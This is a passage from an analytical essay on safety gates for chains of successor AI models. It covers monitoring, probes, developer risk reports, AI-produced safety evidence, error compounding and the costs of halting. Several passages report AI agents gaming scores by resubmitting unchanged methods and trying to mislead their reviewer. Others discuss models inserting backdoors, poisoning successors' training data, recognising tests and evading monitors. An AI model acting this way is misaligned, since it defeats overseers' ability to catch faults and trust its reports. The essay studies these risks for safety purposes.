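Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide limit on more powerful systems should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such a limit has a practical advantage over one based on alignment itself, since developers can test a monitor by planting bad behaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches. But good monitoring would mainly support the second claim in the table, because a model could be easy to monitor and still be badly aligned.

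### Inside the model and in its records

A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in this activity that tend to accompany deception or some other behaviour. In the owl experiments described earlier, a probe still found the inherited trait in models that had stopped mentioning owls and would therefore have passed a behavioural test.

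OpenAI already uses probes in this way. In the monitoring system it described in October 2026, probes screen activity first, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and it still sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review. An AI reviewer checks its largest training runs and internal coding traffic directly, without probes screening them first. For now, OpenAI evidently treats probes as a way to decide what to review next.

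To use probes as proof of good alignment, a developer would need to know what bad alignment looks like inside N. In the owl experiments, the researchers knew what to look for because they had put the preference there themselves. No one has a confirmed example of a highly capable model with hidden aims of its own to train a probe on. A probe trained on artificial examples may miss aims that a model developed on its own, and the developer could not tell from a clean reading that it had missed them.

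Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, because the tasks that staff and customers give a model are real and the model has less reason to suspect a test. METR relied on such records in its 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

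Records are also useful for checking safeguards. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal settings in which a model had taken misaligned actions, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones the system missed to be low in severity. The replay covered failures that OpenAI had already noticed, so it could not show how many others had gone unseen.

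A record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers would catch only one failure in ten, 3,000 sessions with no detected failures bound the failure rate at about 1%, not the 0.1% given by the rule of three. Developers' records may also be less complete than they think. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a failure of safeguards against misuse, not evidence that a model was misaligned. But for eleven months the company did not know that one of its safeguards was off, and anyone writing a safety case in that time would have counted it as working.

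### The developers' own cases

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines concern alignment training, containment and monitoring. They ask developers to clean up training tasks that reward cheating and to keep a model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. Test recognition alone would then be a reason to stop, which is a considerable step towards the margin rule.

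The guidelines also include organisational rules, which call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists and welcomes these points but doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt is reasonable, because a checklist covers only the dangers that somebody thought to put on it, and someone still has to make the argument connecting its items to the claim that the system is safe.

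OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In a post on 18 November, it described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. It also wrote that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can reach.

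Training N+1 in a sandbox is a sensible way to run a dangerous experiment, and good containment can show that N+1 will do little harm while it trains. But the margin rule concerns what N+1 will be like after training, and a sandbox does not remove faults that N has passed on.

Anthropic's published assessments examine misalignment in more depth. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the models then in use posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion. It described eight ways a model might commit sabotage, which SOFX lists. Two bear directly on successors, since a model could insert backdoors that help future misaligned models or poison training data.

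Much of Anthropic's confidence came from Opus 4.6's resemblance to earlier models, which many people had used without signs of hidden hostile aims. This is decent evidence when one model differs little from the last, but it weakens with each successive model. In some tests described in the same report, Opus 4.6 appeared more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, as Axios noted in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

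METR agreed with the overall verdict on sabotage, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was harsher about Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

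Anthropic (2026) stated in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its capability threshold for AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its policy at the time required an affirmative case about misalignment for any model beyond that threshold.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, covered February to July 2026. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also rated the risk from automated research "low". It was less sure of this rating than in February because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could no longer be used to distinguish between them, according to ai.rud.is'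 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing assessments detailed enough to criticise, and for raising its estimate of misalignment risk. But a rating of "low" risk depends on how well aligned a model is, how much damage it could do, and how likely people are to stop it. A badly aligned model with little power could get the same rating. Even if every rating in the assessments is right, readers cannot use them to work out how far Claude's alignment is above the threshold.

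### When AI systems produce the evidence

Developers may soon use an AI system to gather most of the evidence about its successor. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

The assessment has to produce a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the successor, N+1, is not scheming. Some of the work is easy to check, such as whether a piece of code runs, but two parts are much harder. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they must judge what honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models imply about it. They must then combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

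People make mistakes in such judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI systems that do research to be harder to find, because training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that people do not expect, or use arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of one model share training and data, so they tend to miss the same errors.

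Multiple studies provide much less evidence when they can share a mistake. Suppose a model N writes ten studies of its successor, N+1, each with a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that each of them misses the fault if so. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, and adding more studies of the same kind would not bring it below that.

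An overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, whereas in most sciences later work would expose it. Bowkis and colleagues note in a footnote that if N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it. This is the fourth claim in the table, and it is easy to overlook when N+1 itself looks fine.

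The paper contains no experiment, and its comparison between human and AI errors rests on reasoning and examples. It suggests experiments that would help, such as having one team hide errors in AI-written papers and counting how many another team finds. The argument is a good reason to distrust AI-written assurances, but until someone runs such experiments, there is no estimate of how often those assurances would be wrong.

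*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, provides some evidence on the other side. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

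The team tried to make real improvement the easiest way to succeed. An agent's score combined three to five benchmarks, and an agent that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team withheld one further benchmark for each fault.

The best methods beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten faults, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. Training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over. This supports a point Bowkis and colleagues make about proxies, because a developer with only one good test would have mistaken a better score for real progress.

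For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

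A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans. None of the methods the team reported as best came from a flagged attempt. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

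In the part of the study closest to the situation at a gate, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the 65% comes from the kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score.

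Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks because people can check the results, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on why other alignment research is harder to hand over. Both papers can be right, since AI systems may become very good at removing faults that people know how to measure without making it any easier to judge whether an important fault remains. The experiment gives a developer at a gate a reason to expect better aligned models and a productive way to use a halt, but it does not supply the missing assessment of whether important faults remain.

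### Whether any of this shows a margin

No present method shows the margin. All the evidence described here concerns where a system stands, but the margin also depends on where the threshold is. Sonnet 5 brought its model to 65% and Anthropic's full training reached 72%, but nobody knows whether a chain of successors would begin to correct itself at 50%, at 90%, or at no point on that scale.

Developers could look for the threshold by building chains of small models that start with different degrees of alignment and seeing which chains recover. Even if the result were clear, developers would still have to argue that the threshold for small models is evidence about large ones, and Gillen would want to know how they had learned what conditions the large models will face.

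A developer that allows model N to build model N+1 on today's evidence is therefore relying on an absence of observed failures. That may be defensible for a model with limited powers and close supervision, and METR's agreement with some of Anthropic's low ratings suggests that informed outsiders can accept such a decision. The margin rule, taken literally, would still require a halt.

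## How errors build up over successive generations

Suppose developers learned to measure the margin and built a gate with only a 1% chance of a false pass, meaning that it lets through a system below the alignment threshold. This would be far better than anything available today. But a chain of successors has many gates, and one false pass can be enough to make later successors misaligned too.

If each gate has a 1% chance of a false pass, independent of the other gates, the chance of at least one false pass in n gates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% after ten gates and about 39% after fifty. To hold the total to 1% over fifty gates, a developer needs a false-pass chance of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000, at each gate.

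### Gates with the same blind spot

Real gates probably wouldn't be independent, because the same team would run much the same tests on similar systems. In the extreme case, a single blind spot in the tests causes every mistake, so either all fifty gates give a false pass or none do. The chance of at least one false pass is then 1% instead of 39%.

This makes the last 49 gates useless, even though it sounds like an improvement. A fault that gets past the first gate because of a shared blind spot will get past the others too. If the gates were independent, the next one would almost certainly catch the fault, and the developer could return to the last sound system.

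A developer can set an error budget without knowing how closely the errors are related. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adopts a change to itself only if the change passes a statistical test. Each test uses part of one error budget for the whole chain of changes. If the parts add up to no more than 1%, the chance of ever adopting a change that was not an improvement is also at most 1%. This holds even when the errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of each error.

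However, each gate's error rate must hold given everything that happened at the earlier gates. Suppose successors inherit their predecessors' faults, and every gate uses the same tests, which miss one kind of fault that makes up 1% of all faults. The first gate then misses 1% of faulty systems. Every faulty system that reaches the second gate has that kind of fault, so the second gate misses all of them. A later gate can keep its error rate to 0.02% only if it uses evidence that the earlier gates did not.

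Wu and colleagues also require that the system cannot alter the tests or the budget, and they warn that restarting the budget partway through voids the guarantee. A developer that lets model N rewrite the tests for N+1, or that allows itself a fresh 1% every year, would break these conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers average performance on a stated measure and does not limit rare catastrophic failures.

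### Where in the chain the risk falls

The chance of a false pass can differ from gate to gate. Inside a basin of attraction it would fall, because each generation moves further above the threshold and fewer bad systems reach the later gates. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the chance of at least one false pass stays just under 2% however long the chain runs, and the first three gates account for about seven-eighths of that. If the chance at each gate starts at 1% but grows by a twentieth with each generation, perhaps because the threshold is rising faster than alignment, the chance of at least one false pass over fifty gates is about 88%.

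Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose models became more misaligned as they trained repeatedly on their own outputs, also tested gentler conditions than those described earlier. In one experiment, a simulated user praised the model for refusing harmful requests, but the model's compliance with harmful requests on a benchmark still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In another, the researchers trained only on harmless prompts, choosing those they estimated would do the most damage. Compliance rose from 31% to 83% in one model and from 26% to 70% in another. A developer would be unlikely to assemble such a dataset by accident but, as with subliminal learning, reading the data would not reveal the problem.

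Whether risk falls or rises along the chain should affect how a developer divides its error budget among the gates. One option Wu and colleagues give for a chain of unknown length is to allocate half the budget to the first gate, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. These shares never total more than the full budget, but they make the first gate the most lenient. A developer that expects its chain to correct itself should make the first gate the strictest, since a bad system is most likely to turn up there. A developer that expects the risk to rise needs each gate to be stricter than the last, and should probably reconsider whether to build the chain at all.

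### An impossibility result

Stricter gates also reject more good systems. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that, over enough generations, this makes any test-based gate fail.

Scrivens asks for a gate that meets two conditions. Let δₙ be the false-pass rate at gate n, meaning the share of unsafe systems that the gate would accept, and sₙ the share of safe systems that it would accept. The first condition is that the infinite sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe system. The second is that s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … grows without limit, so that improvement never stops. Both conditions are needed because a gate could meet the first alone by rejecting every system, or the second alone by accepting every system.

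The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, no test can meet both:

1. Safe and unsafe systems can produce the same test results, so any result good enough for a pass will sometimes come from an unsafe system.
2. To accept fewer unsafe systems, the developer has to raise the pass mark, which shuts out safe ones too. Scrivens shows that sₙ can be at most C × δₙ^β. Here C and β are constants that depend on how much the results overlap, and β is between 0 and 1.
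3. For the false-pass rates to have a finite total, they must shrink along the chain. Scrivens assumes that they shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, as in the series 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16.
4. The limit in step 2 then makes the share of safe systems accepted shrink so fast that its total is finite as well, and improvement eventually stops.

The proof is short, and Scrivens acknowledges that step 2 is a standard inequality. Applying the inequality to a chain of gates is new.

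The theorem fails if the false-pass rates shrink more slowly than step 3 assumes but still have a finite total. It does not apply if the tests separate safe from unsafe systems perfectly, or if developers restrict the possible changes in advance so that the two groups no longer overlap. It is also irrelevant if the margin is so large that no permitted change could make the system dangerous. Scrivens concedes that tests may be good enough for a short run of perhaps 100 gates with a generous risk budget. Fifty successors would count as a short run, but a 1% budget is not generous.

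The first condition can also overstate risk, because it adds up the false-pass rates as if an unsafe system arrived at every gate. In a self-correcting chain, fewer unsafe systems would reach each successive gate, so the real risk could stay limited even if the false-pass rate never fell. The theorem therefore matters most to developers who doubt that their chain is self-correcting.

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result about statistical tests that share one error budget. They show that if the strength of new evidence at each gate has a fixed limit, the tests must eventually stop accepting changes. A developer that gathers stronger evidence as the chain goes on may avoid this outcome.

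### How many safe successors the best test would pass

For a chain of realistic length, a formula in Scrivens's paper is more useful than the theorem. It gives the share of safe systems, s, that the best possible test would pass:

s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

The formula assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow two bell curves of equal width. Δ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, and δ is again the false-pass rate. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the curve lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because 1% of the curve lies below −2.33.

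Suppose the developer is willing to accept 1% of unsafe systems. It must then set the pass mark 2.33 standard deviations above the average unsafe system. If Δ is 1, the average safe system is 1.33 standard deviations below it, so only about 9% of safe systems pass.

| Separation (Δ) | Safe systems passed at δ = 1% | Safe systems passed at δ = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9% | about 0.6% |
| 3 | about 75% | just under 30% |

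With Δ at 1 and a false-pass rate of 0.02%, if a developer submitted fifty perfectly safe systems to the gate, there would be about a 76% chance that it rejected all of them. Whether such a strict gate is justified depends on how much is lost in a false halt.

Better evidence helps a great deal. Separation grows with the square root of the number of independent tests, so nine such tests, each with a separation of 1, have a combined separation of 3. But if the nine tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined separation is only 1.34, and adding more tests can never raise it above 1.41. At that limit, a gate with a false-pass rate of 0.02% would pass fewer than 2% of safe systems.

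Nobody knows what Δ is for a real successor. Scrivens reports values between 0.059 and 0.091 for random changes to three simulated robot controllers. A test with so little separation is barely better than chance, since at a false-pass rate of 1% it would pass only about 1.3% of safe systems. These controllers are tiny, and an AI company's full set of evaluations might do much better. It might also do worse, since Δ would be close to zero for misaligned models that recognised the tests.

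Scrivens also calculates how many safe improvements the best test could accept over a whole run. If the false-pass rates over N gates are limited to a total budget B, the best plan is to divide B equally among the gates. The expected number of safe improvements accepted is then N times the value of s at δ = B/N. With Δ and B both set to 1, this is about 9 for 100 gates, 18 for 1,000, 33 for 10,000 and 87 for a million. These are best-case figures, because they assume that every candidate is safe. A budget of 1 is also loose, since it would allow about a 63% chance of at least one false pass if every candidate were unsafe.

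Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. With an error allowance of 5%, their test accepted 28.7% of candidates that offered a particular small but real improvement. With the allowance left by the tenth gate, about 0.045%, it accepted 4.6%. At that allowance, no test using the same 512 observations could have accepted more than 14.6%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on their method, acknowledges that such a gate may refuse changes indefinitely. It also leaves open whether the error guarantee holds when the system proposes its own changes, as it would in a chain of successors.

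### Checks based on proof

Scrivens argues that developers can escape the theorem by proving a change safe instead of testing for danger. The method starts from a system known to be safe, whose behaviour is a distance m from the nearest danger. The developer then works out L, the most that behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the system's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Any change smaller than m/L is safe, because it cannot shift the behaviour far enough to reach the danger. In one small robot controller, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the check accepted any change smaller than about 0.0073. When the system reaches the edge of this safe region, the developer verifies it again and calculates a new region.

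This is a small-scale version of the margin rule, with a limit on how much each step can disturb the system. The method is sound wherever someone can calculate m and L.

The contrast between proving and testing is less sharp than Scrivens suggests. The distance check, like a test, is a rule for accepting or rejecting a system. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the check uses the system's parameters, and any set of parameters is either safe or unsafe. A test uses only a few results, which a safe or an unsafe system could produce. The important difference is how much information the gate uses about the system, and a proof is one way to use a lot of it.

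Scrivens tried the check on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the safe region met this standard, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it, so the standard was easy to meet. A model can also predict text very well and still be badly misaligned. By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 6%. Scrivens also estimated L instead of proving it.

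A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports further experiments in which all 18 trained classifiers that Scrivens used as gates failed to meet the two conditions. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because any test with a constant false-pass rate automatically fails the first condition.

The distance check did better but was not perfect. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles while it improved at its task. Over ten rounds in a typical run, its safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as training pushed it towards the obstacles. In one of the five runs, the method accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Without the obstacles, the arm's margin roughly doubled over ten rounds, so improvement can reduce a margin or increase it.

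Scrivens also applied the check to 200 steps of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. The check alone accepted 79% of the steps, and a ten-prompt safety test found no problem with the rest. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with a fifty-prompt test, 20 of the 49 safety tests failed, and the final model did not meet the standard. Scrivens takes this as a sign that the method works with any definition of safety, but it is better evidence that the value of a proof depends on the definition of safety it uses.

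The proof-based check's apparent advantage also depends on the size of the changes. In the 240-parameter controller, it accepted about half of all random changes, but these were roughly thirty times smaller than the ones Scrivens used to judge the classifiers. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size. Over a million gates, Scrivens counts 87 improvements for the best test and about 500,000 for the proof-based check, but this count doesn't measure how much each accepted change achieves.

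The main obstacle to applying the proof to real successors is that it covers only systems close to one already known to be safe. According to Scrivens's own calculation for a model of about 7 billion parameters, the safe region has room for about two small fine-tuning steps. If model N+1 has a different design from model N or starts from random parameters, there is no useful distance between them to measure.

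Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the impossibility theorem deserves checking by others before anyone bases a policy on it. The formula for the best possible test is textbook statistics and does not depend on the rest of the argument.

### Measuring drift

Errors can also build up even when no single approval is an obvious mistake. Statisticians who study medical software call one form of this bio-creep, which Wu and colleagues trace to 2021 work by Jean Feng and two co-authors. A regulator approves an updated program because it is not noticeably worse than the last version, then approves the next update for the same reason. If each update is allowed to be 1% worse than the one before, fifty updates can reduce performance by 39%.

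The obvious remedy is to compare each generation with the first as well as with its predecessor. *SAHOO* (March 2026) does this with a "Goal Drift Index", which runs from 0 to 1 and combines changes in the meaning of a model's answers, in their wording and format, and in their overall distribution. Change in meaning has the greatest weight, at 0.38.

Subramanyam Sahoo had the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly improve its answers to 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles per task. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold of 0.44 at which the process was supposed to stop.

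A second brake estimates the chance that the next cycle will be clearly worse than the best so far, based on the recent trend and how much quality has varied. If this risk score exceeds a calibrated threshold, the developer should consider pausing. A developer could adopt this brake fairly easily, since it requires only a record of past quality scores. But the risk score predicts a loss of quality, so it would probably have missed the misalignment in Abdel Sadek's experiments.

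The drift index has a similar weakness. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the rules Sahoo had set, including 91 fabrications, even though average drift stayed below the threshold. Separate checks for specific faults found these violations, but a developer that relied on the index alone could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The results also need some caution. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled within the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18. The number 170 appears as a count of rule violations, a count of drops in quality and a count of tasks without any such drop. Some of these may be slips, but a reader cannot tell which figures to trust.

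The experiment also differs greatly from training a successor. In each cycle, Sahoo gave the model a new prompt to improve its answer, without changing the model's parameters. Nothing passed from one model to another, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about inherited faults.

A threshold like 0.44 may not be valid for a new kind of system. *SAHOO* set it using three cycles per calibration task and then applied it for up to 20, so even the original experiment went well beyond its calibration. The paper recommends recalibrating for new types of task and new model designs. That requires people to label examples of harmful drift in the new system, and if they could do so reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem at the gate. *SAHOO* also concedes that human oversight may stop working for very capable or deceptive systems, and describes its method as "necessary but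 insufficient".

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold would only limit distance from the starting model, which may itself have faults. A chain of successors that corrected those faults would also drift from the starting model, so a gate that halted on drift alone would stop it.

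## Weighing a false halt against a false pass

A stricter gate means fewer false passes but more false halts, in which a developer stops even though its system was above the threshold. How strict the gate should be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that the current system is below the alignment threshold, L the loss from a false pass, and C the cost of a false halt. If the developer proceeds, it is making a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. If it halts, it is making a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. It should proceed only if pL is the smaller of the two:

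pL < (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p < C/(C + L)

The cut-off for p depends only on the ratio of L to C. If a false pass is 50 times as bad as a false halt, the developer should proceed only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The reliability index converts each cut-off into a margin. In the earlier toy example, the best estimates were 0.85 for the system's alignment and 0.70 for the threshold, with a combined error of 0.112.

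| L/C | Highest acceptable p | Index needed | Margin needed | Margin needed with half the error in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9% | 1.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 50 | about 2% | 2.06 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

That system's apparent margin of 0.15 is enough only if a false pass is no more than about ten times as bad as a false halt. If it is 1,000 times as bad, no score on the scale would be enough unless the developer knew the threshold, T, more precisely. Halving the error in T would make an estimated alignment of 0.92 sufficient. The margin required therefore depends on the stakes and on how much the developer knows.

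The same arithmetic supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer starts with even odds that its system is above the threshold, bringing p down to 2% takes evidence about 50 times as likely to come from a system above the threshold as from one below it. Bringing p down to 0.1% takes evidence about 1,000 times as likely.

L is an average over everything that could follow a false pass, including cases where people catch the fault at the next gate and go back. Better detection at later gates therefore lowers L and allows a less strict gate now, unless the later gates tend to miss the same faults as this one.

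The rule's main weakness is that it assumes a halt removes all of the danger and that C is fixed. Real halts remove only some of the danger, and C grows the longer they last.

### How long a halt should last

If a halt gives researchers time to repair the system, extending it by a month is worthwhile only while the expected fall in p over that month, multiplied by L, exceeds the loss from the delay.

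Suppose L is as large as the loss from halting for 500 months. Another month of halting is then worthwhile if it lowers p by more than 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that p, the chance that the system is below the threshold, starts at 9%. If repairs remove a fifth of the remaining risk each month, the developer should halt for about ten months and proceed when p reaches 1%. If they remove a twentieth, it should halt for about 16 months and proceed at 4%. If they remove only a hundredth, even the first month isn't worthwhile, because it lowers p by just 0.09 points.

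Slow safety research is a reason to go ahead with a 9% risk only if the developer must build the successor eventually and can choose only when. If the developer can abandon the project, it should do so whenever the loss from abandoning it is less than the loss from 45 months of halting, which is 9% of L.

A repair lowers p. A test is valuable for a different reason, because a developer cannot expect it to lower p on average. The possible fall in p after a good result is balanced by the possible rise after a bad one, once each is weighted by its likelihood. Suppose a month-long test flags 90% of systems below the threshold and 10% of those above it. For the system at 9%, a clean result would lower p to about 1% and a flag would raise it to 47%, but the weighted average is still 9%.

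The test is useful because the developer can respond differently to each result. Suppose a repair takes 20 months and always works. If the developer tests first and repairs only a flagged system, the expected loss is equivalent to about 9 months of halting, including the risk from faults the test misses. The expected loss is 20 months if the developer repairs without testing, and 45 if it proceeds at once.

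In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it matters most when one of the choices cannot be undone. A developer can still proceed next month if it halts now, but it cannot go back and halt after losing control of a successor. As the economist Jones notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of its harms are irreversible. Option value is smaller for steps that people can reverse, such as training a weak successor in isolation and deleting it afterwards, which is a good reason to split a large step into smaller ones.

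A halt that produces no new evidence and no repairs has no option value. Since p stays the same, any reason for halting in the first month applies equally in the hundredth, so the halt was either unjustified from the start or should continue indefinitely.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the basic version of the model, if safety research makes no progress, the best plan is always to launch at once or never.

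Bostrom also describes how a pause could outlast its justification. People who give too much weight to immediate costs may decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Even without this bias, the delay could continue if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. A developer can reduce this danger by stating at the start of a halt what evidence would end it and who is working to produce that evidence.

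### What a false halt costs

The most obvious harm from a halt is delay to medical progress. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 5 million a month. That figure is not in serious doubt, but how many of those deaths a halt would cause is very uncertain. A month's halt would cause 5 million deaths only if advanced AI would prevent every death and the halt delayed this by a full month. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general human ability would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach patients.

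The economic cost is also conditional. Jones supposes that AI might raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and says this gives AI the benefit of the doubt. If it did, a year's delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than without the delay. If one developer halts while others continue, the delay to the world's progress would be much shorter than the halt.

A false halt also prevents researchers from studying stronger models. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the most important systems exist, because researchers can then study them directly and use the systems' abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and eventually at 2%. The idea is plausible, but the rates are assumptions. The loss is also easy to overstate, because a developer that halts work on N+1 can still study N and misses only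 what it would have learned from N+1.

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments (promises to stop or add safeguards once a model has a given capability), has applied this argument to 2023. He thinks a global pause that year would have been worse than pausing when the first such commitments implied it. In his view, a 2023 pause would have given up many opportunities for useful alignment research, and for the world to learn about AI, while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

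A critic of if-then commitments replied that a short pause in those years would not have been useful on its own, but would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. Karnofsky and the critic disagree less about what researchers would have lost than about the political effects, and neither offers data on those effects. Karnofsky is probably right about the direct effects, given how much weaker the models of 2023 were. But he also thinks political will to slow AI has fallen well short of what he hoped, so the better-timed pause in his comparison may never happen. A developer that waits for the last safe moment also has to know when that is, which depends on the unknown threshold.

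The disagreement also covers whether people would take later alarms seriously. Bostrom suggests that people may decide a pause that came too early was pointless and refuse the next one. Karnofsky's critic expects an early pause to set a useful precedent. Both effects are possible, and without evidence about which is stronger, a developer should not confidently count the effect on later alarms as a drawback of pausing early.

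If chips and algorithms continue to improve during a halt, developers may also make a sudden leap when it ends, leaving less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, but he gives no measurements. The danger should grow with the length of the halt, so it is a weak objection to stopping for a month and a stronger one to stopping for ten years.

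He also warns that work may shift to less scrupulous developers. This is plausible because, by his account, the leading developer is only a few months ahead, but the size of the loss depends on how competitors respond.

Finally, other dangers continue during a halt, including some that advanced AI might reduce. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI. In Bostrom's summary, waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. For example, if other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a year's halt would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but called any such estimate very speculative.

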